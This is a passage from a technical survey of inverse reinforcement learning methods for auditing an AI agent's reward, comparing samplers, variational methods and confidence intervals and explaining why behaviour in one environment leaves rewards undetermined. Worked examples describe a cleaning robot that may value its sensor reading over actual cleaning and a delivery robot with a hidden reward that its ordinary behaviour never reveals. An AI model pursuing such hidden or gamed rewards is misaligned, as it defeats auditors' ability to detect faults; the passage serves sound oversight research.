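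In a 10 by 10 grid with 20 trajectories from two kinds of agent, the sampler sorted all the trajectories correctly after 500 rounds. With three kinds, it scored only 0.48 to 0.58, where 0 is random sorting and 1 is perfect, because the agents' paths overlapped too much. An earlier test with two kinds of agent and the same settings stopped after 300 rounds and found three groups instead of two. An MCMC run that stops too early can give a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty, so auditors should compare several runs from different starting points.

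Splitting the work among eight processors made the sampler 4.8 times faster, but the sorting score fell from 0.80 to 0.14. The processors' copies of each group became slightly different, so the merging step counted them as separate groups.

### Climbing instead of wandering

Finding the MAP estimate also requires planning, but the search moves steadily toward higher posterior probability instead of exploring the whole posterior. Choi and Kim reduce the computation further by reusing policies already solved. They report no MCMC results for grids with 576 and 1,024 reward weights, but their gradient method found policies whose values were within 0.40 and 0.87 of the demonstrator's, respectively.

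They also prove that several older algorithms, including Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method, return MAP estimates for particular choices of prior and likelihood. Those algorithms therefore give only the peak of the posterior. An auditor can recover some information about the rest with a Laplace approximation around that peak.

### Starting from the Q-values

Getting from rewards to optimal Q-values takes planning, but the reverse calculation takes one step:

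R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over a′ and the sum over s′.

For the junction robot, the Q-value of turning right is 2.43 and the best Q-value in the corridor is 2.7. The reward for turning right is therefore 2.43 − 0.9 × 2.7 = 0, which is correct.

ValueWalk (Bajgar et al., 2024) runs the random walk over Q-values. Each proposed set of Q-values gives the likelihood directly, and the formula above gives the rewards needed to evaluate the prior. A correction factor, det(I − γP̄), converts the prior density from rewards to Q-values, where P̄ is the matrix of transition probabilities between state–action pairs under the policy that the Q-values imply. In practice, omitting this factor made no significant difference to the samples.

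When the steps don't require solving a planning problem, the gradient of the log posterior is easy to compute, which makes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo possible. This form of MCMC treats the current point like a ball rolling over a landscape whose valleys are the probable regions. The gradient steers the ball, so the sampler can move far and still land in a probable region, whereas a random jump of the same length would usually be rejected.

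ValueWalk took 0.20, 0.71 and 0.77 seconds per effective sample in the same three grids, so 1,000 effective samples with 144 states would take about 13 minutes instead of three days. The researchers compared samples from ValueWalk and PolicyWalk in the smallest grid and found that the distributions matched.

In that grid, the agent was heading for a corner worth 10, where the run ended, and avoiding a hazard worth −30. The full sample also revealed a second possible explanation, that the agent was going to the corner to end the run. The posterior allowed the corner to have a mildly negative reward, but only if other states had negative rewards too. An auditor who looked at each reward separately would miss this correlation, and so miss the second explanation. The posterior for the hazard was also strongly skewed, which no Gaussian can represent.

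For larger environments, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that approximates the Q-values. On three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft, this took between 2 and 19 hours.

The method requires as many free rewards as Q-values, so it is a poor fit for an auditor who describes the reward with a few features. An environment with 100 states and four actions has 400 Q-values. If the reward is a weighted sum of five features, the possible Q-values form only a five-dimensional set, and an unconstrained random walk over Q-values would almost always leave it. The auditor would have to sample the feature weights instead and do the planning needed to compute Q-values from them.

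### Learning the likelihood from other agents

*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates the likelihood without Q-values, from the behaviour of an assumed collection of agents with known rewards. To estimate an action's probability under a candidate reward, it uses what agents with similar rewards did in similar states, giving closer matches more weight. AI developers could create such a collection by training agents on rewards they choose. The likelihood would then reflect how trained agents actually behave, if the observed agent learned in a similar way.

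Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on rewards that produce the observed behaviour as both sets of data grow, if the known rewards cover the space of candidates well. With their Gaussian weighting, the estimated likelihood changes only in directions in which the known rewards differ. Two known rewards therefore provide information about only one combination of weights, and an auditor with ten features needs at least eleven known rewards. In a 5 by 5 grid with 25 unknown rewards and three known reward functions, the posterior mean identified the right goal but was wrong in some other states.

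### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The auditor chooses a family of simple distributions q(w), such as Gaussians, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ P(w | O)) = E_q[log q(w) − log P(w | O)],

which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The auditor can't compute it directly, because the posterior contains the unknown constant P(O). But

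log P(O) = F(q) + KL(q ‖ P(w | O)), where F(q) = E_q[log P(O | w)] − KL(q ‖ P(w)).

The left side doesn't depend on q, so raising F lowers the divergence by the same amount. F, the evidence lower bound, involves only the likelihood and the prior. Its first term favours weights that explain the behaviour, and its second penalises distance from the prior.

A variational approximation can only be as good as the family of distributions it is chosen from. A Gaussian over d weights with a full covariance matrix has roughly d²/2 numbers to fit. A common shortcut is a factorised Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent and has only 2d numbers to fit, but it can badly misstate what the auditor has learned.

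Return to the cleaning robot after its first 20 choices, in which "floor cleaned" and "sensor reads clean" always occurred together. The Laplace approximation had the precision matrix

H = [2.25, 2.00; 2.00, 2.25].

Let q be a factorised Gaussian with the same centre and with variances v₁ and v₂. Its divergence from the full Gaussian is

½(2.25v₁ + 2.25v₂ − log v₁ − log v₂) + constant.

The off-diagonal 2.00 drops out because the product of independent errors averages to zero. The minimum is at v₁ = v₂ = 1/2.25 = 0.44.

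| Standard deviation after 20 choices | Full Gaussian | Factorised Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Difference of the weights | 2.83 | 0.94 |

The factorised approximation gives weight i a variance of 1/Hᵢᵢ, which is the variance the weight would have if the auditor already knew all the others. The true variance is the i-th diagonal entry of H⁻¹, which is never smaller than 1/Hᵢᵢ.

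The full Gaussian is a long, narrow ridge, because a higher floor weight can compensate for a lower sensor weight. The KL divergence heavily penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so q shrinks to fit within the ridge's width. Reversing the divergence, so that it averages over the posterior instead of q, would correct the individual standard deviations to 1.46. The standard deviation of the difference between the weights would still be 2.06 instead of 2.83, because q treats the weights as independent and can't represent the trade-off between them.

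An audit depends on the difference between the two weights. Suppose the developers would withdraw the robot if its sensor weight exceeded its floor weight by more than 2. The full Gaussian gives a 24% probability that it does, while the factorised Gaussian gives 1.7%. The robot's behaviour contains no evidence about this, but an auditor using the factorised Gaussian would report that the robot almost certainly doesn't have the fault.

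More data of the same kind makes the error worse. After 2,000 such choices, the factorised standard deviation of the difference would be about 0.1, while the correct value would still be 2.83. Choices that separate the two features reduce the error. After the 10 further choices in the earlier example, the factorised value is 0.77 and the correct value is 0.91. The same risk applies wherever features overlap, including in Bou and colleagues' variational audit of language models.

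### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar's approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL) uses variational inference to avoid repeated planning. It trains two neural networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state-action pair. The other outputs Q-values, which determine the Boltzmann probabilities of the observed actions. For two consecutive observations, (s, a) and (s′, a′), the Q-values imply a reward of Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′). An extra term in the objective, weighted by λ, trains the first network to assign this implied reward a high probability density. This term replaces planning, so fitting takes one training run and needs no model of the environment.

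AVRIL fitted the control tasks in one to five minutes. On intensive-care records, it predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics with 75% accuracy, compared with 70% for plain imitation. In a small grid world, its uncertainty about the reward was highest where there were few demonstrations, as it should be.

The size of the uncertainty is another matter. AVRIL learns a single set of Q-values and ties the rewards to it, so the reward posterior ignores all the other Q-values that would explain the behaviour. The objective also lets λ set the width. Suppose the implied reward is 0 and the prior is N(0, 1). The terms that contain the reward's variance v are then

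−½(v − log v) − ½λ log v

for each observation, and their sum is highest at v = 1 − λ. A thousand identical observations multiply both terms by a thousand, which leaves the answer unchanged. The variance therefore reflects a setting that the auditor chose and not the amount of evidence. Bajgar and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments: when λ was too low, AVRIL returned the prior, and when it was too high, the posterior collapsed towards a point.

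### Q-based variational IRL

Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning (QVIRL), which appeared in August 2026, combines variational inference with ValueWalk's reversal. A neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each optimal Q-value, along with a list of numbers that the method uses to calculate how strongly any two Q-values are correlated. The correlations are essential because only the gaps between Q-values affect the agent's choices. The Q-values must therefore be able to vary together, which a factorised distribution would not allow.

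QVIRL uses approximations in two steps. The formula for rewards contains the maximum of several Q-values, which isn't Gaussian even when the Q-values are. QVIRL therefore builds up the maximum two actions at a time and replaces each intermediate result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The average of the Boltzmann probabilities over uncertain Q-values has no exact formula, so QVIRL uses a known approximation that moves the probabilities closer to equal as the uncertainty grows.

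Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, each with five five-step demonstrations. They tuned λ in AVRIL's favour on separate grids and used ValueWalk's samples as the reference.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
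| Distance between predicted policy and ValueWalk's | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| Score of a new agent trained on the mean reward (random = 0, optimal = 100) | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

The third row shows a problem that an auditor could easily overlook by checking only how well a method predicts actions. AVRIL's predicted actions were only slightly further from the reference than QVIRL's, but its 90% intervals missed the true reward almost half the time.

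QVIRL captured the tails of the posterior less accurately than ValueWalk. When the researchers trained cautious agents to do well in the worst 10% of cases, the agent based on QVIRL scored 49.7 in those cases, while the agent based on ValueWalk scored 62.1. This gap matters more to an auditor than the averages do, because audits often concern unlikely but harmful rewards.

QVIRL also works from raw images, which no earlier Bayesian method had done. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 on the video game Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that returns only a point estimate. Nobody knows the correct posterior for these games, so the scores can't be used to judge calibration. Outside small grids, QVIRL needs a hand-set number to balance the prior against the data, and this number affects the width of its posterior.

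QVIRL's objective can overstate uncertainty when there are many observations of the same choice. It takes the logarithm of each action's average probability under q, whereas the evidence lower bound averages the logarithm of the likelihood over q. A wide distribution can match the agent's action frequencies as well as a narrow one, so q need not narrow as observations accumulate. For a robot that cleans 90% of the time, with the same prior as before, QVIRL's formulas estimate the reward for cleaning at about 3.1 ± 1.8, even with unlimited data. The exact posterior would be 2.20 ± 0.07 after 2,000 choices. Tests on the 8 by 8 grids were unlikely to reveal this problem, because they had only 25 observed actions spread over 64 cells.

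### Confidence intervals without a prior

An auditor who distrusts priors can use a frequentist method. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026; first released December 2025) construct confidence intervals for quantities that depend on an unobserved reward. They assume a maximum-causal-entropy agent with a known discount factor.

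The method starts from the fact that the logarithm of the agent's policy, log π(a | s), is itself a reward that would produce the observed behaviour. The true reward may differ, but both rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies in that environment. An auditor can therefore estimate how much the agent would lose, measured by its own reward, if it followed the intended policy instead. The method estimates the policy and the values with flexible machine learning, then adds a correction that removes most of the bias from errors in those estimates.

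In simulations with 2,500 to 10,000 trajectories, the 95% intervals contained the true value 90% to 97% of the time. At 10,000 trajectories, the correction cut the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 in one task and from 0.064 to 0.009 in the other. Collecting this many trajectories is easier with an AI system than with people. To get an interval for the reward itself, the auditor must add a convention, such as setting the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state.

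For the cleaning robot's first 20 choices, the log policy gives log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the sum of the weights, and the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 3.7. The choices don't determine the difference between the weights, so the formula gives no interval for it. A Bayesian auditor would report the difference as 0 ± 2.83, which a reader could mistake for something learned from the choices. However, the 95% means that intervals computed this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated records, not that this interval has a 95% probability of containing it. An auditor who needs the probability that the sensor weight is larger still has to choose a prior.

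### Choosing a method

| Method | Planning during the fit | Problems handled | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | When a proposal changes the optimal policy | Small MDPs | Correct if the walk runs long enough |
| Gibbs sampler for several rewards | For every likelihood | 100 states, two or three rewards | Correct if run long enough on one processor |
| MAP with Laplace | For each new policy on the way up | 1,024 weights | Covers one peak and misses skew |
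| ValueWalk | None | Grids in minutes, control tasks in hours | Correct in grids, approximate elsewhere |
| Kernel-density IRL | None, but needs agents with known rewards | A few weights | Depends on how well the known rewards cover the candidates |
| AVRIL | None | Medical records and control tasks, in minutes | Much too narrow |
| QVIRL | None | Video games from images | Good in small grids with few data, untested elsewhere |
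| Frequentist intervals | None for the log policy | Two state variables and four actions | Close to the stated coverage with thousands of trajectories |

When the reward depends on a few named features and a computer can solve the environment in a fraction of a second, sampling the weights by MCMC is practical and requires no assumptions about the posterior's shape. If the agent chooses between finished outputs, sampling is even faster because it needs no planning, and there is little reason to use a factorised approximation.

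Auditors of larger systems may have to use a variational method. They can first run it on a small version of the problem and compare its results with those of an exact sampler, a use that Bajgar and colleagues suggest for ValueWalk. They can also test the method without a sampler by simulating choices in which two features always occur together and giving the features independent Gaussian priors of equal width. A sound method will leave the standard deviation of the difference between the two weights at its prior value, however many choices the auditors simulate.

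## What behaviour in one environment cannot reveal about reward

A posterior over rewards may be wide because the auditor has seen too few choices. More observations will narrow it, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number. It may also be wide because two features always occurred together in the situations the auditor saw, as the floor and the sensor did for the cleaning robot. Repeating those situations won't help, but observing the agent in other situations in the same environment may. Some very different rewards, however, lead to the same behaviour in every state of an environment, so an auditor could not tell them apart even by placing the agent in each state and watching it forever. Statisticians call this partial identifiability.

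### Potential shaping

The best-known way to construct such rewards is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Let the reward depend on the whole transition, R(s, a, s′), and let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, with zero for states where a run ends. The shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proof that a Boltzmann-rational agent behaves identically under R and R′ takes three steps. First, add up the extra terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, discounting each step by a further factor of γ:

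[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each positive term cancels the negative term of the next step, and the last positive term shrinks to zero because γ is below 1. Every trajectory that starts in s therefore loses Φ(s), whatever the agent does.

Second, every policy's Q-value falls by this amount, so the best policy is still the best and

Q*(s, a; R′) = Q*(s, a; R) − Φ(s).

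Third, Boltzmann choice depends only on the gaps between the Q-values in a state. Subtracting Φ(s) from all of them leaves the gaps unchanged, so

P(a | s, R′) = P(a | s, R).

The same argument covers maximum-causal-entropy agents, because their bonus for randomising doesn't depend on the reward.

### Two rewards for one robot

Suppose a delivery robot moves between a depot, a workshop and a server room. From the depot, it can go to the workshop or the server room. From either of those, it can return to the depot or stay. Every move succeeds, γ = 0.5 and β = 1.

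The first candidate reward function gives 3 for each trip from the depot to the workshop and 0 for every other move. The best plan is to shuttle back and forth, which is worth 3 + 0.25 × 3 + … = 4 starting from the depot. The second candidate uses a Φ of 3 at the depot and 0 elsewhere, which subtracts 3 from the reward for every move out of the depot and adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the reward for every move into it.

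| Move | First reward | Second reward | Q-value, first | Q-value, second | Probability under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to workshop | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Depot to server room | 0 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 5% |
| Workshop to depot | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 73% |
| Stay in workshop | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 27% |
| Server room to depot | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 73% |
| Stay in server room | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 27% |

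An auditor who inferred the first reward would report that the robot values deliveries, while one who inferred the second would report that it places no value on deliveries, dislikes entering the server room and likes returning to the depot. Both reports fit every choice the robot could make in this building.

### What each kind of behaviour determines

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain possible when an auditor has unlimited data of a given kind. Besides potential shaping, they needed a transformation that they call S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same:

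Σ T(s, a, s′) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) R₁(s, a, s′), for every s and a.

If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, an agent that chooses actions by their expected reward will behave the same whether the two rewards are 1 and 1 or 5 and −3, because both pairs average 1. The reward of a transition that cannot happen in the environment can take any value without affecting behaviour.

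| What the auditor knows perfectly | How the reward can still vary |
|---|---|
| Optimal Q-values | S′-redistribution |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy, with β known | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Trajectories sampled from such a policy | The same, plus any change to transitions the agent cannot reach |
| An optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
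| Trajectories sampled from an optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states visited |

In symbols, R₁ and R₂ give the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if some function Φ satisfies

Σ T(s, a, s′) [R₂(s, a, s′) − R₁(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′) + Φ(s)] = 0, for every s and a.

We have already seen that shaping leaves the policy unchanged. The reason nothing else can vary is that the policy determines the gaps between Q-values, since

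log P(a | s) − log P(a′ | s) = β[Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, a′)].

Two rewards with the same policy therefore have Q-values that differ, in each state, by the same amount for every action. Shaping one reward by that amount makes the Q-values equal, which implies that the average rewards for every action are also equal.

For an optimal policy, the condition is much looser. R₂ keeps the optimal actions of R₁ if and only if some function Ψ satisfies

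Σ T(s, a, s′) [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), for every s and a,

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Ψ is then the value function of R₂. This result assumes that the agent takes every optimal action with some probability, so the auditor can treat an action it never takes as inferior. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would still fit.

An auditor learns even less from the trajectories of an optimal agent. An optimal delivery robot that starts at the depot never enters the server room. It might still receive a reward of 10 for each step it stays there, provided that the penalty for entering is more than 6. Entering would then be worth less than −6 + 0.5 × 20 = 4, so the robot would keep delivering parcels. But if somebody carried it into the server room, it would never leave, and the auditor could not predict this from any record of its ordinary work.

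### Why mistakes are informative

How often a Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes shows how much better one action is than another. At the depot, the delivery robot chooses the workshop over the server room 95.3% of the time, and the natural logarithm of those odds, 0.953 to 0.047, is 3. In the workshop, it chooses to leave 73.1% of the time, which gives a logarithm of 1. The auditor can conclude that the choice at the depot matters three times as much to the robot as the choice in the workshop. A perfect robot would make the better choice every time in both places, so the auditor could tell which option was better but not how much each choice mattered.

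The six moves in the table have six unknown rewards. The Boltzmann-rational robot's choices determine three numbers, the gap at each place, and leave the three values of Φ free. The perfect robot's choices determine only the sign of each gap. In general, if there are N states with m actions each, and rewards depend only on the state and action, there are Nm unknown rewards. Boltzmann-rational choices determine N(m − 1) numbers, leaving N free.

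Skalse and colleagues found the same advantage when an agent compares pieces of trajectories. If its comparisons follow the Boltzmann formula, they reveal the exact reward of every possible transition, because each transition is compared with an empty piece, whose total reward is zero. Error-free comparisons reveal only how the pieces rank by reward. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends on the precise form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times. If the agent's errors followed another pattern, the auditor would infer the wrong differences in reward.

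The results for noisy agents also assume that β is known. Since behaviour determines only the product of β and the reward scale, an auditor who doesn't know β can learn the ratios of the gaps but not their sizes.

An ambiguity like that from reward shaping also arises when an agent chooses between finished outputs. Suppose a chatbot picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Its choices stay the same if both rewards change by an equal amount that depends only on the prompt. An auditor therefore cannot tell from these choices whether the chatbot favours some prompts over others, or determine the weight of a feature that has the same value for both answers, such as the prompt's topic.

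### When the transition probabilities change

This ambiguity matters little when training a copy of the agent for the same environment, because every reward consistent with the Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour has the same optimal policy there. It becomes a problem when an auditor uses an inferred reward to predict what the agent will do in a different environment.

Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that behaviour in one environment does not constrain the average reward of any state and action whose transition probabilities change in another. For any true reward R₁, any old and new transition probabilities T₁ and T₂, and any function L(s, a), some reward R₂ fits all the behaviour in the old environment, because it is an S′-redistribution of R₁ there, but has an average reward of exactly L(s, a) in the new one wherever the transition probabilities have changed. The proof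 treats the rewards of the possible next states as unknowns in two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

For example, suppose an action in the original environment leads to x or y with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 in both cases. In the new environment, the action leads to x 60% of the time. A reward of −504 for x and 506 for y still averages 1 under the old probabilities, but averages −100 under the new ones.

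The theorem is less worrying when rewards cannot be so extreme. If the auditor's prior limits rewards to between −3 and 3, an old average of 1 means that the reward for x is between −1 and 3, so the new average is between 0.6 and 1.4. A small change in the environment then causes only a small uncertainty. But if the action now always leads to x, the action's average reward could be anything from −1 to 3.

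Theorem 4.2 also depends on allowing the reward to depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute, and the theorem does not apply. Whether this restriction is reasonable depends on the agent. A coding agent's reward may depend on whether its tests pass, which only the next state shows. The auditor can rewrite such a reward by adding the test result to the state, but only if somebody recorded the result.

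Even with this restriction, shaping can cause errors in a new environment. A shaping term that depends on the actual next state is harmless, because it cancels along a trajectory for any transition probabilities as long as γ stays the same. But a reward on states and actions can include only the average of Φ(s′) under the old probabilities, which may be wrong under the new ones. For example, the delivery robot's two rewards are equivalent while the workshop door works. Suppose the second reward pays 1.5 for the action "return", and somebody locks the door while the robot is inside, so that both of its actions leave it where it is. Under the first reward, the robot has no preference and tries the door half the time. Under the second, each attempt earns 1.5, so it tries the door 82% of the time.

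### What a weighted sum changes

If the reward is w·φ, the auditor can no longer add an arbitrary shaping term, because the result might not be a weighted sum of the listed features. A change of weights u goes undetected only if it acts as a shaping term on average:

Σ T(s, a, s′) u·φ(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for every s and a and some Φ.

A short list of features usually cannot be combined into a shaping term. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, average rewards have 400 dimensions and shaping terms span only 100 of them, so five features chosen without regard to shaping would almost never combine into one. An important exception is a feature with the same value at every step, such as a fixed penalty per step. If runs never end, this feature is always a shaping term with constant Φ, so behaviour cannot determine its weight.

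The delivery robot's features are less fortunate. Suppose the list contains "delivering", "entering the server room" and "returning to the depot". The first reward then has weights (3, 0, 0) and the second has weights (0, −3, 1.5). Both are on the line

w = (3, 0, 0) + t(−2, −2, 1),

and every point on this line produces the same behaviour. If the auditor leaves "returning" off the list, only (3, 0) fits, and the robot seems to care about deliveries alone. If the auditor leaves off "delivering" instead, the unique answer is −3 for entering the server room and 1.5 for returning. Each list makes the reward unique and fits the behaviour perfectly, but they give opposite answers to the question of whether the robot values deliveries.

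*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theory to continuous states and actions. It shows that if two rewards produce the same behaviour in a maximum-causal-entropy agent with runs of fixed length, they differ only by shaping, except in situations that have probability zero. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the directions that behaviour leaves undetermined are exactly those in which the fitting problem, without any prior, has zero curvature. Each such direction is a combination of features whose expected total is never changed by the agent's actions.

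They also prove that these directions are the same at every w. An auditor with a simulator can therefore find them before observing the agent, for instance by setting w to zero and simulating random behaviour. If the curvature is positive for the starting states in the record, more data of the same kind will help. If it is zero for those states but positive for others, the auditor needs data from the others. If it is zero for every possible starting state, the auditor needs a different environment or an extra assumption.

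Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in the remaining directions, the squared error, weighted by the curvature, falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the error to about a tenth. This result holds even if no reward on the list produces the agent's behaviour, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting weights, which may not be the agent's own.

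### Other ways to buy uniqueness

Economists usually fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. Kang reproduces a proof by Magnac and Thesmar (2002) that this uniquely determines every other reward, given the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor is engine replacement, whose cost the researcher knows. Kang stresses that an anchor is a normalisation, so it doesn't rule out any behaviour.

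The delivery robot shows how much an auditor's conclusion depends on the choice of anchor. An auditor who sets the reward to zero for staying put and for entering the server room gets the first reward, while one who sets it to zero for staying put and for delivering gets the second. Nobody knows the true value of any of these actions to the robot, so neither choice is evidence about its actual reward.

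Assuming that rewards depend only on the state rules out some reward functions. According to Kang, this assumption makes the reward unique up to an added constant exactly when every non-constant Φ would make the shaped reward depend on the action. The delivery robot's building meets this condition, but no state-only reward fits the robot's behaviour. Its choice at the depot would require the workshop to be worth 6 more than the server room, while its choices in those two places would require them to be worth the same. An auditor who checked the fit would discover that the assumption was wrong.

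Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular neural-network method, relies on the same restriction. It fits a reward for each state and a separate shaping term. Kang shows that, even with this restriction, the method recovers the reward only if transitions are deterministic, the data cover a suitably connected set of states, and training converges exactly.

### What a posterior does with undetermined directions

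All rewards that produce the same behaviour have the same likelihood. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the likelihood as flat across this set of rewards, and adds a normalisation to select one of them. A Bayesian auditor uses a prior instead, and the data don't change the relative probabilities that the prior gave these rewards, as in Ramachandran and Amir's four-state example. The data can shift beliefs about an aspect of the reward that they don't determine only if the prior links it to one that they do.

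Suppose the auditor gives the delivery robot's three weights independent Gaussian priors with mean 0, correctly sets β = 1 and collects unlimited data. The posterior then puts all its probability on the line of weights that fit the data.

| Weights (mean ± standard deviation) | Delivering | Entering server room | Returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior standard deviation 2 | 1.67 ± 1.33 | −1.33 ± 1.33 | 0.67 ± 0.67 |
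| Prior standard deviation 0.2 | 1.67 ± 0.13 | −1.33 ± 0.13 | 0.67 ± 0.07 |
| Prior standard deviation 2, "returning" not listed | 3 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | not listed |
| Prior standard deviation 2, "delivering" not listed | not listed | −3 ± 0 | 1.5 ± 0 |

The first two rows have the same centre, the point on the line closest to the prior mean of zero. Along the line, the posterior's spread exactly equals the prior's. The second auditor's error bars are narrow because of the chosen prior spread of 0.2, though they look like the result of a large, informative dataset. If the robot's true weights are (3, 0, 0), this auditor's estimates are about ten standard deviations off on all three. A narrow posterior therefore does not prove that the data identify the reward.

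An auditor can find which combinations of reward weights the data leave undetermined by repeating the fit with a prior twice as wide. With plenty of data, the posterior spread of an identified combination hardly changes, while the spread of an undetermined one doubles. This check misses the ambiguities in the last two rows because the feature list has already removed them. To find those, the auditor would have to add plausible features back and see whether the posterior widens.

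Some combinations of weights are the same everywhere on the line. The weight for delivering minus the weight for entering the server room is always 3, as is the weight for delivering plus twice the weight for returning. An auditor can safely report that the robot prefers delivering to entering the server room, but not that it likes delivering or dislikes entering.

### Reporting the whole set

The feasible reward set contains every reward consistent with the observed behaviour. Reporting this set avoids choosing a prior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a set for several imperfect agents that share a reward. For each agent, the user states an upper limit on how much value its policy loses compared with the best one. Each limit becomes a set of linear constraints on the reward, and the feasible set contains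 the rewards that satisfy all of them. The method needs no Boltzmann formula or other model of the agents' mistakes.

Observing another agent can shrink the set of rewards consistent with the behaviour, but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new agent tries state–action pairs that the others did not, and if the stated limit on how far it is from optimal is small enough compared with the time it spends on those pairs. If the agents are varied enough, the set can approach the set of rewards that an optimal agent's behaviour would support, even if none of the observed agents is close to optimal. An auditor might use several checkpoints of one AI system as the agents, but would have to assume that they share a reward and justify a limit for each.

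Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, which removes the ambiguity of scale. A constant reward still always fits the observed behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. The behaviour can rule out a suspected reward, but many other rewards, both harmless and harmful, may remain possible.

### Reporting the centre

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, look for a fair representative of the feasible set. Many existing methods in effect pick an arbitrary member, which may not be the true reward. Others plan for the worst member, which is hard to compute and requires a limit on the size of rewards because the feasible set is unbounded. Bayesian methods average over the set, so the result depends on the prior.

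Lazzati and Metelli prove that even a uniform prior between −1 and 1 on the reward for each state and action can make some policies more probable than others before the auditor has seen any data. Suppose an agent can stay where it is forever or move permanently to a room where it can repeat either of two actions. If γ is close to 1, its best choice depends on which of the three repeated rewards is highest, and two of the three are in the room. The uniform prior therefore gives a probability of about two thirds that the agent will move. An auditor who used this prior would initially expect agents to seek places with more options.

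Lazzati and Metelli replace the limit on rewards with limits on the values and on the gaps between Q-values that the rewards produce. This gives every policy under consideration the same prior weight. The average over the feasible set, its centroid, then has a simple formula, up to scale and an added constant. For an optimal agent, it is 1 for the action the agent takes and 0 for the others, in every state it visits. For a maximum-causal-entropy agent it is log π(a | s), the reward that van der Laan and colleagues used for their confidence intervals. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, it is

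log [π(a | s) / max π(a′ | s)], with the maximum over the actions a′.

For the delivery robot, this formula gives 0 for going to the workshop and for returning to the depot, −3 for entering the server room and −1 for staying put. The result is another shaped version of the first reward, with Φ equal to the optimal value of each place. The robot's usual action always scores 0 and its rarer actions score less, so the centroid restates the policy as a reward. An auditor can estimate the centroid from recorded behaviour without planning or knowing the transition probabilities, but cannot learn from it why the robot acts as it does.

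Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroid's predictions for a new environment on grids of 10 by 10 cells. They reversed the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right, and planned with the centroid from the original grid. The resulting policies tended to repeat the original action in each cell. That is a reasonable default for imitation, but an agent trying to reach a particular cell would have pressed the opposite arrows.

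## Choosing the situations in which to observe the agent

An auditor of an AI system can usually copy the system, put the copies in purpose-built environments and run each one hundreds of times, whereas an economist studying what a worker values has only the job offers the worker happened to get. Using several environments can remove much of the ambiguity that a single one leaves, because a candidate reward then has to fit the agent's behaviour in all of them.

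### Building environments from scratch

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a perfectly optimal agent with a reward for each state. They call two rewards equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment with those states. They prove that R and R′ are equivalent exactly when R′ = αR + c for some constants α > 0 and c. No experiment can distinguish equivalent rewards, but they differ only in their units and zero point. Experiments also can't rule out a constant reward. Observing the agent in the right environments can remove all other ambiguity.

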